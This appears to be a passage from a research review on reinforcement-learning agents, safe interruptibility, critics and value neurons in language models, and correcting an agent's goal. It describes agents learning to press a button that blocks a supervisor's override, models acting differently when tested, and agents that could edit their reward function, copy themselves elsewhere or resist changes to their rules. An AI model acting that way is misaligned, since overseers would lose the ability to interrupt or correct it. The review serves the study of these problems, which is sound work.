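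A developer can avoid this by choosing what to record. Suppose the software records a jam as a failed "forward" but a supervisor's override as "stop". Q-learning then treats the jam as a fact about the doorway and learns to avoid it, while still ignoring the supervisor. This works only if someone knows in advance which changes the agent should ignore. Langlois and Everitt add that it isn't possible for every kind of override, such as those of the simulating supervisor, which reacts to what the policy does in another state.

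An indifferent agent doesn't support the supervisor either. If the button lay on the shortest route, a Q-learning robot would press it just because it was on the way. Orseau and Armstrong also point out that we may want an agent to prepare for some interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2am every night, which an indifferent agent wouldn't do.

An override also often indicates that the agent was about to do something bad, so some developers train agents to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can fail. In its example, a supervisor intervenes when a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. In the doorway example, the agent could avoid every override either by pressing the button or by never leaving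 the start.

One remedy is to penalize both interventions and departures from an earlier policy that can already partly do the task. With both penalties, performance improved more steadily when interventions carried little information about the task. But if the earlier policy has learned about a button that prevents interventions, the penalty for interventions would still favour pressing it.

### Policy gradients, actor-critics and planners

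Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible. In the doorway example, an agent trained with an ordinary policy gradient learns to press the button because its average return is 0.81 after pressing and 0.45 after going straight.

A common precaution is to leave overridden steps out of the actor's update. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, do this with PPO for simulated drones. They set the advantage to zero whenever a supervisor is flying:

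$$\tilde A_t = \begin{cases} A_t & \text{if the agent's own action is executed} \\ 0 & \text{if the supervisor overrides it} \end{cases}$$

Masking the overridden step prevents the actor from being updated on actions it didn't choose. But the critic still learns from what actually happened, so in the doorway example it would value the doorway at 0.5. If V is the critic's value for the start, the TD error there would be 0.9 × 0.5 − V = 0.45 − V for going straight and 0.81 − V for pressing the button. The actor would still learn to press the button, because the override affects the updates for earlier steps through the critic's values.

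*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) notes that with masking, the actor learns nothing from overridden steps, so it can remain unreliable in the states where it most needs a supervisor.

TD3 and SAC should behave more like Virtual Sarsa if they record executed actions and use one-step targets, because their critics' targets use the action the actor would choose next, not the one the supervisor imposes. None of these experiments tested either algorithm. If this reasoning is right, the critic's target matters more than whether an agent has a separate policy.

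REINFORCE is harder to place. Langlois and Everitt tried it on a one-step choice between actions that pay 1, 0 and −1, with a rule that favours whichever actions the policy considers unlikely:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi) \propto e^{-3\pi(a)}$$

The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability about equally between the best and the middle action and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

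A planner's response depends on whether its world model learned from executed or intended actions. If the model learned from executed actions, it predicts that "forward" leads through the doorway, and the robot goes straight. If it learned from intended actions, it predicts a stop half the time, and the robot presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealized planner that can learn any deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense.

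### What the proofs require

Q-learning is guaranteed to learn the optimal action values only in the limit, and only when it stores them in a table with a finite number of states and actions. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent must execute every action in every state infinitely often. Random exploration normally ensures this repeated execution, but a supervisor can prevent it by overriding the agent's actions.

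If the supervisor always stopped the robot in the doorway, the robot would never execute "forward" there, and the Q-value for that action would stay at its initial value. If that value were 0, going straight would look worthless, and even a robot trained with Q-learning would press the button.

Orseau and Armstrong have the agent ignore some stop orders, but less often as training goes on. In one schedule they prove sufficient, the chance of ignoring an order at step t is 1/log t. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop orders, which is a high rate for an emergency button.

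Another problem with empirical Sarsa is that its equations may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where committing to the best action triggers an override, which makes that action no longer the best.

The assumption that each Q-value is learned separately doesn't hold for neural networks. A network trained on many examples of robots being stopped in doorways might also lower its estimate for going forward in them. In the example, the estimate only has to fall from 1 to just under 0.9 for pressing the button to look better. Rainbow's result is encouraging, but it comes from a tiny grid where the agent could try everything many times. Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

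In an informal test, Möhn interrupted agents balancing a pole on a cart whenever the cart moved too far right. The cart's average position shifted left, from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa. Möhn drew no firm conclusion. These interruptions ended the episode instead of replacing an action, so the theory doesn't predict that Q-learning would ignore them. Many real off switches probably also end the episode.

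An agent can also perform badly after an override, even if it never learned to avoid overrides. Conrad and colleagues trained drones with a memory that keeps updating while a supervisor is flying. After the supervisor handed back control, probes could recover less about the task from that memory, and the drones collided more often, even though they had experienced overrides in training. Conrad and colleagues then gave the network a signal showing when its last action had been replaced, and processed that signal separately from the drone's other observations. Their best design cut collisions after an override by 74%.

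## What changes when the policy is a language model

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make some responses more likely than others. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. For a maths problem, a program may give 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended requests, a separate network called a reward model often scores the response.

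A language model can generate text without a critic or a reward model, so developers normally release only the policy. Outside inspectors then have no value function to examine, and some training methods never produce one.

### Training with and without a critic

PPO trains a critic alongside the language model. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) describes the critic as roughly the size of the policy, so training requires far more computing resources. But the critic can assign credit within a response. If the chance of solving a problem falls from 50% to 20% after a wrong sum, a good critic's estimate drops at that step, and PPO makes the step less likely.

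GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ_r is the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the mean is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the correct steps of a wrong answer. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

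The 0.25 is an estimate of the prompt's value, but the training code discards it after the update and no network learns to predict it. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning that such group averages generally can't replace a critic, and argues that the success of language-model training must have other causes too.

Open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Interest in critics has since revived, partly because each response takes a lot of compute on long tasks. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses. GRPO caught up when batches were larger, because larger batches average out the noise in its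 estimates but can't remove a critic's systematic errors. On maths problems, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic at about 1,000 responses per update. On longer tasks at a computer terminal, GRPO needed about 2,000 to match PPO, though those results come from one training run per setting.

How much a critic's errors affect the policy depends on a setting that Wei and colleagues call α. For the first token of a long response, the actual outcome gets a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the advantage estimate, and the critic's predictions along the way get the rest. The outcome's weight is 51% at α = 1.5, 14% at α = 0.5 and almost nothing at α = 0.1. VAPO, a newer critic-based method, introduced this kind of adjustment to keep the outcome's weight from shrinking as responses get longer.

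Even a developer who keeps the critic should be careful about inferring the policy's expectations from it. In the maths runs, Wei and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer and a worked solution, which the policy did not receive. A critic with that information can predict failure when the policy has no information indicating an error.

Some researchers train language models by Q-learning. *Q-SFT* (2024) explains that this usually means adding a new output layer for the values, because predicting returns is very different from predicting the next token. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes a version without the extra layer, which trains the model's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) as Q-values. An inspector could read these logits much like a DQN agent's outputs, whereas logits trained with PPO or GRPO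 are not Q-values.

### The reward implied by a policy

Recovering the reward is easier with a language model. The inspector knows the dynamics exactly, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and developers usually don't discount. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that under these conditions every reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, so the inspector can recover the reward by subtraction, as in the corridor.

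A language model outputs probabilities rather than Q-values, but developers often penalize it, with some strength β, for moving away from the base model they started with. If training reaches the optimum, the soft-optimal relation holds with the base model as the starting point:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

When we add this up over a whole response y to a prompt x, the values in the middle cancel:

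$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

Suppose the prompt is "2 + 2 =", the base model answers "4" or "5" with equal probability, and only "4" earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the best policy answers "4" 88% of the time. The left-hand side is then 0.28 for "4" and −0.72 for "5". These differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

In this sense, a fine-tuned language model contains a reward function. Strictly, the reward is in the difference between this model and its base model, so an inspector needs both. Because V*(x) is unknown, the result can rank responses to one prompt but can't compare responses to different prompts. For a single token, the formula gives an advantage, so a token may score highly only because of what it leads to.

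### When the implied reward misleads

The formula assumes that training finished. If the model in the example had reached only 70% for "4", the two numbers would be 0.17 and −0.26, and an inspector would conclude that the right answer was worth 0.42 more than the wrong one, when the true difference is 1. As with the half-trained corridor agent's Q-values, the inspector couldn't detect the mistake from the numbers alone.

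The formula also assumes a penalty for distance from a base model. Wei and colleagues used no such penalty in their objective for PPO and GRPO, so there is no β to put in the formula. And a model that runs commands or searches the web receives text it didn't write, which makes the next state uncertain. This brings back the problem Skalse and colleagues identified, that Q-values determine only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes.

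The implied reward may also carry over poorly to new text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how a training step on one response changes the implied reward of another. The change depends partly on whether the two responses use the same tokens, so training a model to prefer an answer may not raise the implied reward of a paraphrase, even though a person would score both the same.

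*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) tests whether the implied reward can guide a model through MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model wrote four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, and the search kept the one whose probability had risen most relative to the base model. Averaged over three models, this solved 63.5% of the problems, while choosing a candidate at random solved 66.1%. Nearly all of that gap came from one model. On GSM8K, an easier set of problems, the implied reward beat random choice, 92.8% to 90.7%. The implied reward seems to carry some information about which steps are good, but not enough to rely on.

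### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues mainly aimed to find value estimates inside the network. If a capable policy has to distinguish promising lines of reasoning from hopeless ones, its activations might contain an estimate of its chance of success, even if it was never trained to make one.

Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, and Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to turn one layer's list into a predicted value V. The model answered questions, and each answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The probe learned by TD learning, so its training reduced the squares of these errors:

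$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) \quad \text{during the answer}, \qquad \delta = r - V(s_T) \quad \text{at the end}$$

With γ = 0.99999, V is effectively the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from its current text.

They then ranked the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on each one and removed the lowest-ranked. The probe predicted success about as well with under 1% of the neurons as with all of them. They call these remaining neurons "value neurons". The result held for several small and medium-sized models and for tasks that included coding and following instructions.

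The predictions are useful but imprecise. Xu and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher value than one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model wrote anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 over four models and two sets of questions. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. Before an answer, the probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard the question looks. The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because it used whichever number of neurons worked best. At the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

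Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created these neurons. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in a base model with the top 1% in two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. About 44% were the same, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

### What happens without them

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses value neurons by setting the top 1% in a single layer to zero and giving the model the MATH500 problems again. It normally gets 75.2% right. For comparison, they repeated the test with random neurons, neurons picked using a probe for the next token, and neurons picked using Wanda, a general measure of importance.

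| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

They also checked whether the damage was specific to reasoning, using layer 2:

| Test | Kind of task | Normal | Without value neurons |
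|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model clearly depends on these neurons, but it is less clear that it needs them for the value estimate. A neuron can carry information about success and also serve other functions, and setting it to zero removes both. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might pick different neurons, and that some of the chosen neurons may simply have unusually large activations. Size alone probably doesn't explain the damage in layer 2, because when they zeroed several kinds of neurons and weights there that were already known for extreme size, accuracy on MATH500 fell by at most 9.4 points. They also thank Nell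 Watson for an independent replication but don't give its results.

The factual-recall test covers only layer 2, where zeroing the value neurons did the least harm. In layer 5 the model got almost nothing right, and it may have lost the ability to write coherent answers. Long solutions are also more easily ruined by small errors than short ones. If the damage made each step go wrong 1% of the time, a fact recalled in one step would be correct 99% of the time, while a solution with 70 steps would be correct only about half the time. General damage could therefore look like damage to reasoning alone. Testing recall with the layer 5 neurons zeroed, and reasoning on problems that take only one or two steps, would help distinguish the two.

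### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected, much like a temporal-difference (TD) error. Xu and colleagues looked for something similar in language models. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct completions estimates the value at that point, and the change in this estimate from one paragraph to the next is the TD error.

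A second probe learned to predict these errors from the activations during each paragraph, using only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. It again needed only a small subset of neurons. In the examples shown, one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. But averaged over all layers, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the measured errors. Zeroing value neurons in earlier layers disrupted the layer 5 neuron's pattern, while zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly affected it. That test zeroed the top 20% of value neurons, compared with 1% in the accuracy tests.

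When this probe chose among the four candidate paragraphs, the three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. In this test, the trained probe picked good steps better than the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The probe had the advantage of learning from measured outcomes on the same kind of problem, but it also did better on GSM8K without retraining.

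### Expecting to be right and wanting to be right

Value neurons show that the model estimates whether it will be right, but not what its goals are. Xu and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so the probe learned to find whatever predicts them. Had they rewarded answers with an even number of words, a successful probe would have found something that predicts even word counts, but nobody would conclude that the model's goal was to write an even number of words.

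The estimate also depends on what the model is about to do. A low value could mean the question is too hard or the model is about to get it wrong on purpose. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the internal estimate and the model's behaviour might help identify models that act differently when they detect a test, but they haven't tried it.

A high value is just as ambiguous, because a model that cares about the truth, one that wants approval and one that continues the text in a likely way could all expect to get the same sum right. An inspector could distinguish some of these by telling the model that the grader will accept a particular wrong answer. If the value rises as the model starts to write that answer, the neurons track expected reward rather than correctness. For a model rewarded by its own grades, as in the experiments by Africa and Ting, expected reward and correctness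 would differ most of the time. This test would still show only that the model forecasts reward. To show that the model pursues reward, the inspector would have to raise the forecast for one option and see whether the model chooses that option more often. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future work.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is another way to inspect the policy, and it sometimes includes an explicit aim. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), found that this reasoning is becoming less dependable as many of the properties that make models possible to monitor weaken.

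### Reading preferences from activations

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to reading a model's preferences, because they started from its choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose between two tasks. From these choices they calculated a utility score for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's scores and 0.94 with Qwen's, and they remained fairly accurate for topics left out of training.

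They then steered Gemma by adding the vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracting it from the other's. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task's activations the vector was added to. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Value neurons have not yet been tested this way.

Gemma's preferences changed with the character it was playing. By default, the probe scored responses to harmful requests well below responses to harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the order reversed. The scores from a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text didn't reverse, so the words in the prompt probably weren't the only cause. The vector from the default character also steered the choices of all six other characters tested, from about 5% to 95% on average.

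These models seem to reuse one direction for "the option I favour", while the prompt helps determine which options score highly on it. An inspector who reads the scores in one context therefore learns the preferences of only one character. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stay the same under every character and found no clear sign of them. The scores also concern which of two tasks to do now, so they may reveal little about what a model would pursue over a long project. If a model chose strategically while being tested, the probe would be trained on misleading choices.

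*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* compares language models' activations for rewarded and punished tiles after training in simple mazes. The directions for reward and punishment were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, express more doubt, refuse more requests and go back over their work more often. The directions had these effects even in models that had not been trained on the mazes, and the results were largely the same when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning.

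This suggests that the model already had a general representation of things going well or badly, and that training attached the tiles to it. If so, finding that direction in another model wouldn't tell an inspector much about that model's goals. The inspector would still need to find out which outcomes the model represents as going well.

### Inside reward models

A developer can also inspect the reward model. Like a critic, it has a single output, which suits attribution. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of software tools, builds on this. The score is the last layer's activations h multiplied by a fixed list of weights:

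$$\text{score} = w_r \cdot h$$

The score is a weighted sum of the entries of the vector h. Each part of the network adds a vector to h, so the score splits into one contribution per part. If the weights are (2, −1) and two parts add (1, 0) and (2, 1), they contribute 2 and 3 to a total score of 5. The tools adapt several methods developed for ordinary language models. One shows how the score changes from layer to layer. The tools' developers tried them on two reward models, with about 695 pairs of better and worse responses for each.

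Sparse autoencoders can help describe what the contributions are about. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose score depends on features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. One feature responded to structured text about calculations or programming, and another to ethical matters such as privacy. Both tended to occur with responses that people preferred. There were too many features to examine by hand, so a language model wrote the descriptions. These descriptions are guesses until someone edits the features and checks how the score changes. *SAFER* (2025) applies the same technique to features related to safety.

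Most reward models remain black boxes, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Some give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, but these scores cover only what the designers thought to measure.

A reward model shows what training rewarded, which may differ from what the policy learned to pursue. It is most useful as a source of candidate proxy goals. For example, if it scores answers higher for including structured calculations, an inspector can ask the released model questions that don't need a calculation and see whether it calculates anyway. If a program checks the answers instead of a reward model, the inspector can look for candidate proxy goals in the program's code and in the wrong answers it accepts.

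## How to correct the goal once it is known

If an inspector finds that an agent is pursuing a goal its designers don't want, the designers can correct the reward function immediately. The agent's behaviour may take much longer to change.

Suppose the designers change the reward for entering the goal in the corridor from 1 to −1. A planner that scores two-step plans with the explicit reward function immediately predicts −1 for walking to the goal and 0 for everything else, so it never enters the goal again.

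A Q-learning agent has to enter the goal once more to learn that the reward there is now −1. With a step size of 0.5, this visit lowers Q(2,right) from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0. Q(2,left) is still 0.81, so the agent turns back the next time it reaches cell 2. Its other Q-values are still based on the old reward and shrink only gradually as it moves through the corridor.

An actor-critic agent that has a 99% probability of stepping right from cell 2 takes even longer to correct. The next time it enters the goal, the advantage is −1 − 1 = −2, but the softmax scales the update by the 1% probability of stepping left, so even with a step size of 1, the probability of stepping right falls only to 98.96%. If the critic's prediction stayed at 1, the agent would enter the goal almost 30 times before it became more likely to turn back than to step right. Developers can edit a policy's weights or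 activations instead of retraining it, as researchers did with the CoinRun, maze and Sokoban agents, but they first have to find the relevant features.

### Planners that keep the old goal

Most planners also use learned values, which go out of date when the reward changes. If the corridor planner looks only one step ahead and uses its old value function, it will still walk from cell 1 to cell 2, because cell 2 has a value of 1 in that function. The −1 affects its choice only when it is next to the goal. In the corridor it can then turn back, but in other environments it might not be able to.

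*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test of how well an agent adapts to a local change in reward. The agent can finish at T1 for a reward of 4 or at T2 for a reward of 2, and once it gets close to T1 it can't leave the area without ending the episode. After training, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and for a while the agent practises only inside that area. A good planner should then head for T2 from everywhere else. MuZero adapted much better than Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes rewards back over many steps, but still fell well short of ideal.

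In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues ran a similar test on PlaNet and DreamerV2 with a simulated robot arm. Neither agent adapted. Agents that kept their old experience went on overestimating the reward at T1, while agents whose old experience was cleared learned the new reward there but forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes that the agent forget old experience only near the change.

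Wan and colleagues also compared three simple planners that stored everything in tables. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted when the task changed. One of the other two updated only the value of its current state, so the values of states it wasn't visiting never reflected the change. The other used a model that predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the agent would keep behaving as before.

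These agents had to discover the new reward for themselves. Correction is easier when a developer can write down the new reward, because they can recalculate the reward for every stored experience before retraining. This removes the outdated rewards but keeps what the agent has learned about the rest of the environment.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a value function with the goal stored separately. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features φ, such as reaching the goal or using a door, where the weights w set how much each feature is worth. The agent learns successor features ψ, which predict the discounted amount of each feature that will follow an action:

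$$r = \phi \cdot w, \qquad \psi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \psi_\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

TD learning can train ψ the same way it trains Q, with each feature in place of the reward. When the goal changes, the developer changes w but not ψ.

Suppose cell 1 of the corridor has a door that ends the episode, and the agent has learned successor features for always walking right. At first only the goal is worth anything, so the weights are 1 for the goal and 0 for the door. The designers then decide that leaving by the door is worth 2:

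| First action, then always right | Goal feature | Door feature | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell 1, right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cell 2, left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cell 2, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In cell 1, the agent immediately switches from walking right to leaving by the door. In cell 2 it still walks right, although going back and using the door would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The successor features are calculated as if the agent will keep walking right after its first step, so they don't take the door into account.

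Barreto and colleagues therefore store successor features for several policies and give each action the highest value it gets under any of them, a method they call generalized policy improvement. A second policy, trained to leave by the door, has a door feature of 0.9 for stepping left from cell 2. With this policy included, stepping left has a value of 1.8, so the agent turns round.

They also prove a limit on how much return the agent can lose after a change of weights. If the stored policies were optimal for weights w_j, the successor features produce values within ε of the right ones, and φ_max is the largest size of the features, then

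$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \varepsilon\Big)$$

With γ = 0.9 and no errors, raising the door's weight from 0 to 2 gives a limit of 20 × 2 = 40. That limit is useless because no return in the corridor exceeds 2. A change of 0.01 would give a limit of 0.2. The guarantee is mainly useful for small corrections, or when the agent has already trained on a similar goal.

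The method worked well even with large changes. In a series of 250 navigation tasks with different rewards, its average return was more than twice that of a method that reused old policies, which did about twice as well as Q-learning. A simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 targets also got better at reaching 8 others. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly. Still, no choice of weights will penalize an agent for breaking vases if none of its features detects broken vases.

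### A value for each part of the reward

The features can also be named parts of the reward function. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes proposes that an agent learn a separate value for each part and add them up when it compares options. An inspector could then see whether a plan's high value comes from yesterday's command or last week's. A developer could also remove one part, which would immediately change the agent's values. The agent's policy would still generate plans based on old habits for a while, but Byrnes expects the agent to reject them using the corrected values.

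Values that are added together must all be based on the same future behaviour. Suppose we train one Q-function for the goal and another for the door, each on the assumption that the agent will later do whatever is best for that reward alone. Bumping into the wall in cell 1 scores 0.81 for the goal plus 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for the door, a total of 2.61. Leaving by the door scores only 2. The agent will bump into the wall forever, because the total for bumping counts both rewards as still to come.

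MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues avoided this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) by making every value a prediction for the actor's current policy. They gave SAC's critics one output for each part of the reward. A simple version did worse than ordinary SAC, but an improved one matched it overall across eight environments.

The researchers also measure each part's influence, or how much the agent's preferred action would change if that part were removed. A part can have a high value and almost no influence if its value is the same whatever the agent does. In a walking task, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the agent mostly stood still. When the researchers started with a penalty weight of 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, the agent made more progress early on. In a landing task, the predicted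 reward for landing was wrong after touchdown because the agent's observations didn't include how long it had been still. Adding a timer to the observations improved the prediction.

These examples show that separate values can help developers find and fix problems during training. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that developers can't tell from the new weights how the agent will behave once it has retrained. Since SAC's actor chooses actions without the critic, changing a finished agent's weights doesn't affect its behavior until training resumes.

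### Do people understand the separate values?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Neither saliency maps nor bars showing the value of each reward type significantly improved their understanding when used alone, but the two together did.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reported better results. Participants judged which rewards an agent weighted most heavily, 127 of them for cars on a motorway and 159 for Pac-Man agents. The bars helped significantly in both settings. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants judged the priorities correctly 44–55% of the time with the bars and 18–26% without them. However, the bars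 didn't make participants feel much more confident.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well, because the bars nearly displayed the answer. For Pac-Man, the researchers had used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were right. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that people need further explanation before they can act on such displays.

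The bars show only the parts that the designers named, which is a bigger problem for alignment. A bar chart for CoinRun would have one bar, "coin", even though the critic's high value at the end wall hardly depended on the coin.

### Separate assessments with a simple rule on top

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests training perhaps dozens of "assessment functions", each of which predicts one thing about a plan. A short function then combines these predictions into a single desirability score. People can read and change this function because the complicated learning happens inside the assessment functions.

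In his rough picture of the brain, one assessment might predict whether a plan leads to eating a lot. The brain adds points to such a plan when the person is hungry and subtracts them when the person is full, so preferences change without any new learning about food.

We can combine a plan's scores in ways other than adding them, such as taking the lowest. Suppose one plan scores 1 for finishing the task and 0.2 for keeping people informed, while another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, 1.2 to 1, but taking the lowest favours the second, 0.5 to 0.2, which may be what we want if both requirements are essential.

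Byrnes says he has no specific plan for what the assessments should be or how to train them. To train one that detects deception, for example, developers would need reliable examples of deceptive plans. Each assessment could also learn a proxy, and a planner would favour plans that its assessments mistakenly rate highly. Adding a simple rule on top of the assessments wouldn't fix either problem. The agent might also try to stop people changing the rule, as the TI-considering agent did with its reward function.

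### What a critic is likely to learn

In *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), Towards_Keeperhood argues that the central problem is getting an AI's critic to value the right things. The essay's example is a hypothetical chatbot with an actor that proposes replies, a world model that predicts the user's response, and a critic that scores the world model's "thoughts". People reward replies that seem helpful, harmless and honest. The critic starts with no human-like values, and training favours functions that are simple for a neural network to learn and predict reward well.

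Honesty seems like a good candidate, because the world model probably already registers when a reply conflicts with what it represents as true. But it probably also registers when a reply conflicts with the user's beliefs. Suppose users hold false beliefs on 10 out of 100 questions and reward the replies they believe. A critic that favours true replies predicts 90 rewards correctly, while one that favours replies the user believes predicts all 100. The two critics seem about equally simple, so training should favour the one that matches the user's beliefs.

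Better grading would help but might not be enough. If the graders were always right, both critics would predict every reward correctly, and the training data would not favor honesty. The same ambiguity arises when the coin is always at the end of the level. Towards_Keeperhood also suggests hiding information about the training process from the AI, or stopping the critic's training before it learns to value reward directly.

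The critic might also learn a messy set of patterns that happen to predict reward but match no human concept. One commenter thinks this is more likely for a critic than for a world model, because the world constrains a world model in great detail, while a critic only has to fit a single number. Another replies that this number can provide a lot of information over a long training run if a capable judge assigns it.

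Experiments with small agents support part of this argument, since the critics in CoinRun and Ninja relied on the end wall and on memorized details of levels. But those critics learned from scratch in a single game, so they provide little evidence about a critic built on a network that already has human concepts. Towards_Keeperhood accepts that today's language models are different, and that learning from human text probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. The essay also describes a separate critic as an advantage, since it at least gives developers a clear place to look for the goal.

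### The dispute over "The Era of Experience"

In a 2025 book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience. To keep such agents aligned, they suggest a reward function that is a neural network and adapts to each user. If someone asks for help getting fitter, the function might reward a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback would adjust the combination whenever the results were unsatisfactory.

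Byrnes replied the same year in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. His first objection is that a capable agent could exploit any such combination. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If feedback counts towards the reward, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Letting feedback choose among 100 adjustable signals doesn't help if every combination of them is dangerous. The same limit applies to successor features, because changing the weights helps only if some set of weights expresses what we want.

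His second objection is that the agent judges new plans with its value function, which may differ from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. Much as a person refuses an addictive drug, an agent could go against its reward function by editing that function or copying itself to another computer. The reward function would respond only after the agent had carried out the plan, when it could be too late to correct the agent.

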